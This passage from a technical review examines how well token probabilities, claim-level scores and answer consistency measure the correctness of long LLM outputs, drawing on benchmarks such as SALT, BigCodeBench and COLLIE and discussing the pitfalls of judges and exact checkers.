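If a method never rates two outputs equally, a value of 0.32 means that it matches the human's preference on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval for that value is 0.04 to 0.56. The sample also left out pairs where the human had no preference (81% of the SciQ pairs), so the figures describe the clearer cases. Stacey and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check, and it is enough to show that the near-zero result for long texts may be due as much to poor labels as to sequence probability.

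Their experiments with probes support the same conclusion. When tested against AlignScore's ratings, a probe trained on an LLM judge's verdicts scored 0.66 on short answers, almost as high as a probe trained on AlignScore itself (0.69). On long biomedical answers, the scores were −0.08 and 0.39. The two labelling methods are therefore nearly interchangeable for short answers but seem to measure different things in long ones. A probe may do well on long texts partly because it has learned the peculiarities of the method that labelled its training data.

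### Splitting a text into claims

A common remedy is to label and score each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the text into short statements that someone could check one at a time.
2. An LLM judge or an entailment classifier compares each statement with a source, such as an encyclopedia article.
3. A program finds the tokens that express each claim in the original text and combines their probabilities.

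The token probabilities in the third step still mix doubt about the fact with doubt about what to say next. Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and other colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to isolate doubt about the fact. At each position, an entailment classifier compares the model's other likely tokens with the one it chose. The confidence is

P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

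where the chosen token counts towards the same meaning, and tokens that neither agree nor contradict drop out. Suppose that after "Darwin was born in" a model gives "1809" a probability of 0.50, "Shrewsbury" 0.40 and "London" 0.10, and writes "Shrewsbury". Its plain probability is 0.40. But "1809" would only have started a different claim, so the comparison is with "London", and the confidence is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Multiplying these values over a claim's tokens gives the claim's score. Like semantic entropy, the method misses misconceptions that the model has learned well.

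In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) argue that splitting an answer into claims and checking them both add noise, and that a claim taken out of context loses its connection to the model's original probabilities. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tried claim extraction on scientific answers and often got tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims from one answer. Trivial claims, such as that Darwin was a scientist, are both probable and true, so including them could raise an AUROC without helping anyone find errors.

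As with whole answers, random label errors do more damage when most claims are true. A true claim that the source article doesn't mention also counts as unsupported, which is the same problem as an incomplete reference answer.

### Long reasoning with a checkable conclusion

Müller and colleagues avoided claim labels by using questions whose final answers a program can check. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, ten to each prompt. The average length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP's arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged in a separate response whether each option was correct. The label covers only that judgment, so a response with faulty reasoning still counts as right if its judgment is right.

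They computed claim-conditioned probability for each whole response by multiplying over all its tokens. The scores fell close to zero whether or not the response was right, because a product of so many values below one tends to be tiny. They also blame grammatical words that carry no information about the claim, and mistakes by the entailment classifier, since one wrong decision can dominate the product.

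The result shows that such a product is useless as a stated probability, but it doesn't test claim-level scoring, which the method was designed for. It also doesn't show whether sequence probability can rank long responses, because very small numbers can still be in the right order. Müller and colleagues studied calibration and did not use AUROC to compare methods. They also left out perplexity because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1, although its reciprocal, the length-normalised probability, always falls in that range.

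Their best score was answer consistency, the share of the other samples that reached the same conclusion. They found it well calibrated across models and datasets, and describe this as the first large-scale evidence that calibration over meanings persists in multi-step reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues had already tested written reasoning, and their results were less favourable.

Two features of the benchmark make consistency look somewhat better than it may be. First, three of the four options in each multiple-choice question are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would always agree with itself and be right 75% of the time. Second, the main summary statistic is the correlation across bins between accuracy and confidence, measured as agreement. This correlation would be 1 even if accuracy rose steadily from only 60% to 70% as confidence went from 0 to 1, so a high value doesn't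 show that confidence equals accuracy.

Another way to score a long response is to use only the tokens of its final answer. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues recorded the probability of the letter that each model chose. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter for nearly every question, as did two reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral. The letter's probability is then little help in identifying doubtful questions. But other reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1's distilled models, often weighed several options in their reasoning, kept their probabilities more spread out, and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. The difference was more closely associated with the developer than with model size or architecture, which suggests that training causes it, though nobody has tested this directly.

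### Outputs with only one right form

Amit and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by building a benchmark, SALT, from generated tasks that each have exactly one right output, divided into small units. The main analysis covers six tasks, including multiplying matrices, writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence, and listing in order every animal (or member of another category) mentioned in a passage. A unit, such as one number in a matrix, is right if it is identical to the expected unit in the same position. They tested more than 50 models.

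The sum of a unit's token log-probabilities ranked right units above wrong ones better than any other score tested, including averages, entropies and the model's stated confidence, and by a statistically significant margin. But when units were compared within a single output, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.70. Paraphrase can't explain this weak result, because each unit has only one acceptable form. Token probabilities are therefore often a poor way to locate the errors in a long output.

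The fixed positions may explain part of it, though. Suppose a passage mentions a cat, a horse, an owl and a fox, in that order, and the model lists only the horse, the owl and the fox. All three units count as wrong, because each is one place too early. The model had good reason to be confident about them, so the labels make its probabilities look worse than they are. When Amit and colleagues allowed the two sequences to shift against each other, measured accuracy rose, most of all on a logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a right number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. That is reasonable for matrices and less so for lists. (They also argue that shifting can lower precision, but in their example both output units match after the shift, so precision by their own definition is 100%, not 40%.)

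Ranking worked much better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units. Amit and colleagues therefore use the AUROC for lines, pooled over all outputs, as their main measure. Some of that improvement could come from differences between easy and hard problems, even if the score contains no information about where the errors are within a problem. Suppose 99% of units are right on an easy problem and 60% on a hard one, with independent errors. A score that depends only on which problem a unit belongs to has an AUROC of 0.80 for units and 0.95 for lines of ten units. The AUROC is higher for lines because about 90% of the easy problem's lines are entirely right, compared with fewer than 1% of the hard problem's.

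However, errors in these outputs were not independent. When 15% of the units so far were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To find out whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the beginning of outputs on the DNA task and had the model write the next unit again. Introducing errors lowered the chance that the next unit was right, even though the correct unit depends only on the input. Correcting errors raised that chance by a smaller amount.

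Every token probability is conditional on the text before it, so a model that has made an error can still give high probability to what it writes next. The calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an output to above 0.5 near the end, while accuracy declined. A claim late in a text may therefore need a lower score than its token probabilities alone would give it.

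Reasoning before the output raised accuracy but made the scores worse at ranking correct outputs above incorrect ones. The size of this loss is uncertain. The paper's main text gives a relative fall in AUROC of 23.3%, while an appendix gives medians of about 2% for prompting a model to reason, 5% for models trained to reason, and 11.6% for both together. A loss is expected because the scores cover only the final output. An output copied from a faulty trace can be as probable as one copied from a sound trace, as in the example of multiplying 17 by 24.

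### Code and text with formal rules

Many tasks have countless right outputs, but a program can still check each one. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* used two such tasks. In BigCodeBench, the model writes Python programs, and the paper counts a program as right only if it passes all the unit tests for its task. Each unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In COLLIE, the model writes text that must follow formal rules, such as a sentence with a set number of words and a given last word, and a program checks the rules. Neither task therefore needs a reference answer for grading.

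The log-probability of the greedy answer did well on code, as did EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal representations vary across sampled answers. Dividing the log-probability by length hurt performance on nearly every kind of task in the paper, and giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning hurt it in most settings. The code result supports the plain score, because no judge or word-overlap measure could have produced its advantage there by penalising long answers. Length may still matter because harder tasks often need longer programs. A score that falls with length may therefore partly measure difficulty, and normalising would remove that information.

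The comparison ranks scores by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game, and the score with the higher AUROC wins. A score rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of winning. The rating shows how often a score has the higher AUROC, but not how well it separates right from wrong programs. The comparison covers only five models on BigCodeBench and nine on COLLIE, and drawing 100,000 games from their results adds no evidence. The paper reports accuracies for answers found by beam search, so the greedy program whose probability supplies the score may sometimes differ from the program that the tests checked.

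Neither version of the score is a sensible estimate of a program's chance of passing, which averaged between 7% and 35%, depending on the model. Anyone who needs a calibrated estimate has to fit one to programs with known test results. On SALT, the method with the lowest calibration error replaced each score with the share of correct units in its bin. This also made the ranking worse, partly because it gave all the units in a bin the same score.

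COLLIE also shows how judges can fail when a valid answer differs from the reference. For example, two sentences can both have nine words and end in "river" but be about different things. One of the two judging prompts in *Addressing Pitfalls* asks whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one, so even a judge that answers this correctly will reject a valid sentence with a different meaning. The other prompt presents the reference as an example and asks whether the proposed answer is correct. Only the largest judges, using this second prompt, ranked the confidence scores in an order that correlated with the exact checker's.

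### What exact checks can get wrong

An automatic checker applies its rule without error, but the rule can be incomplete. If a task asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but no test contains a duplicate, a function that only sorts will pass. A model may well give such mistakes high probability, since a common solution to a similar task is both easy for it to write and likely to pass a weak test. Labeling these answers correct would then make probability look like a better predictor of correctness than it is. Tests can also be too strict, for instance by requiring an exact error message that the task never specified.

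To check a mathematical answer, a program has to find the final answer in the response and recognise it even if it is written in a different form. A speed of 3 × 10⁸ metres per second is the same as 300,000 kilometres per second, but a strict comparison of the numbers would reject it. Müller and colleagues found simple numeric matching inadequate for SciBench, a set of university science problems, because the problems involve units and complicated calculations. They instead used Llama 3.3 70B, one of the twelve models under test, as an LLM judge to group equivalent numerical answers.

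A failed extraction can also affect both the score and the label. In the same benchmark, an arithmetic response gets a consistency of zero if the extractor can't find a number in it. If the response is also marked wrong, the low score looks like a correct prediction of an error. It is one if the model never reached an answer, but not if the model wrote the right answer in a form the extractor missed.

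Results from checkable tasks may not carry over to factual questions either. Amit and colleagues ranked confidence scores by AUROC on SALT and compared that ranking with the rankings on two other benchmarks. At the level of whole lines, the rank correlation with AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.68, but agreement with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was weak. Theory also gives a reason for caution, because the rules that help a model with programs and sums don't help it recall a birthday that rarely appears in its training data.
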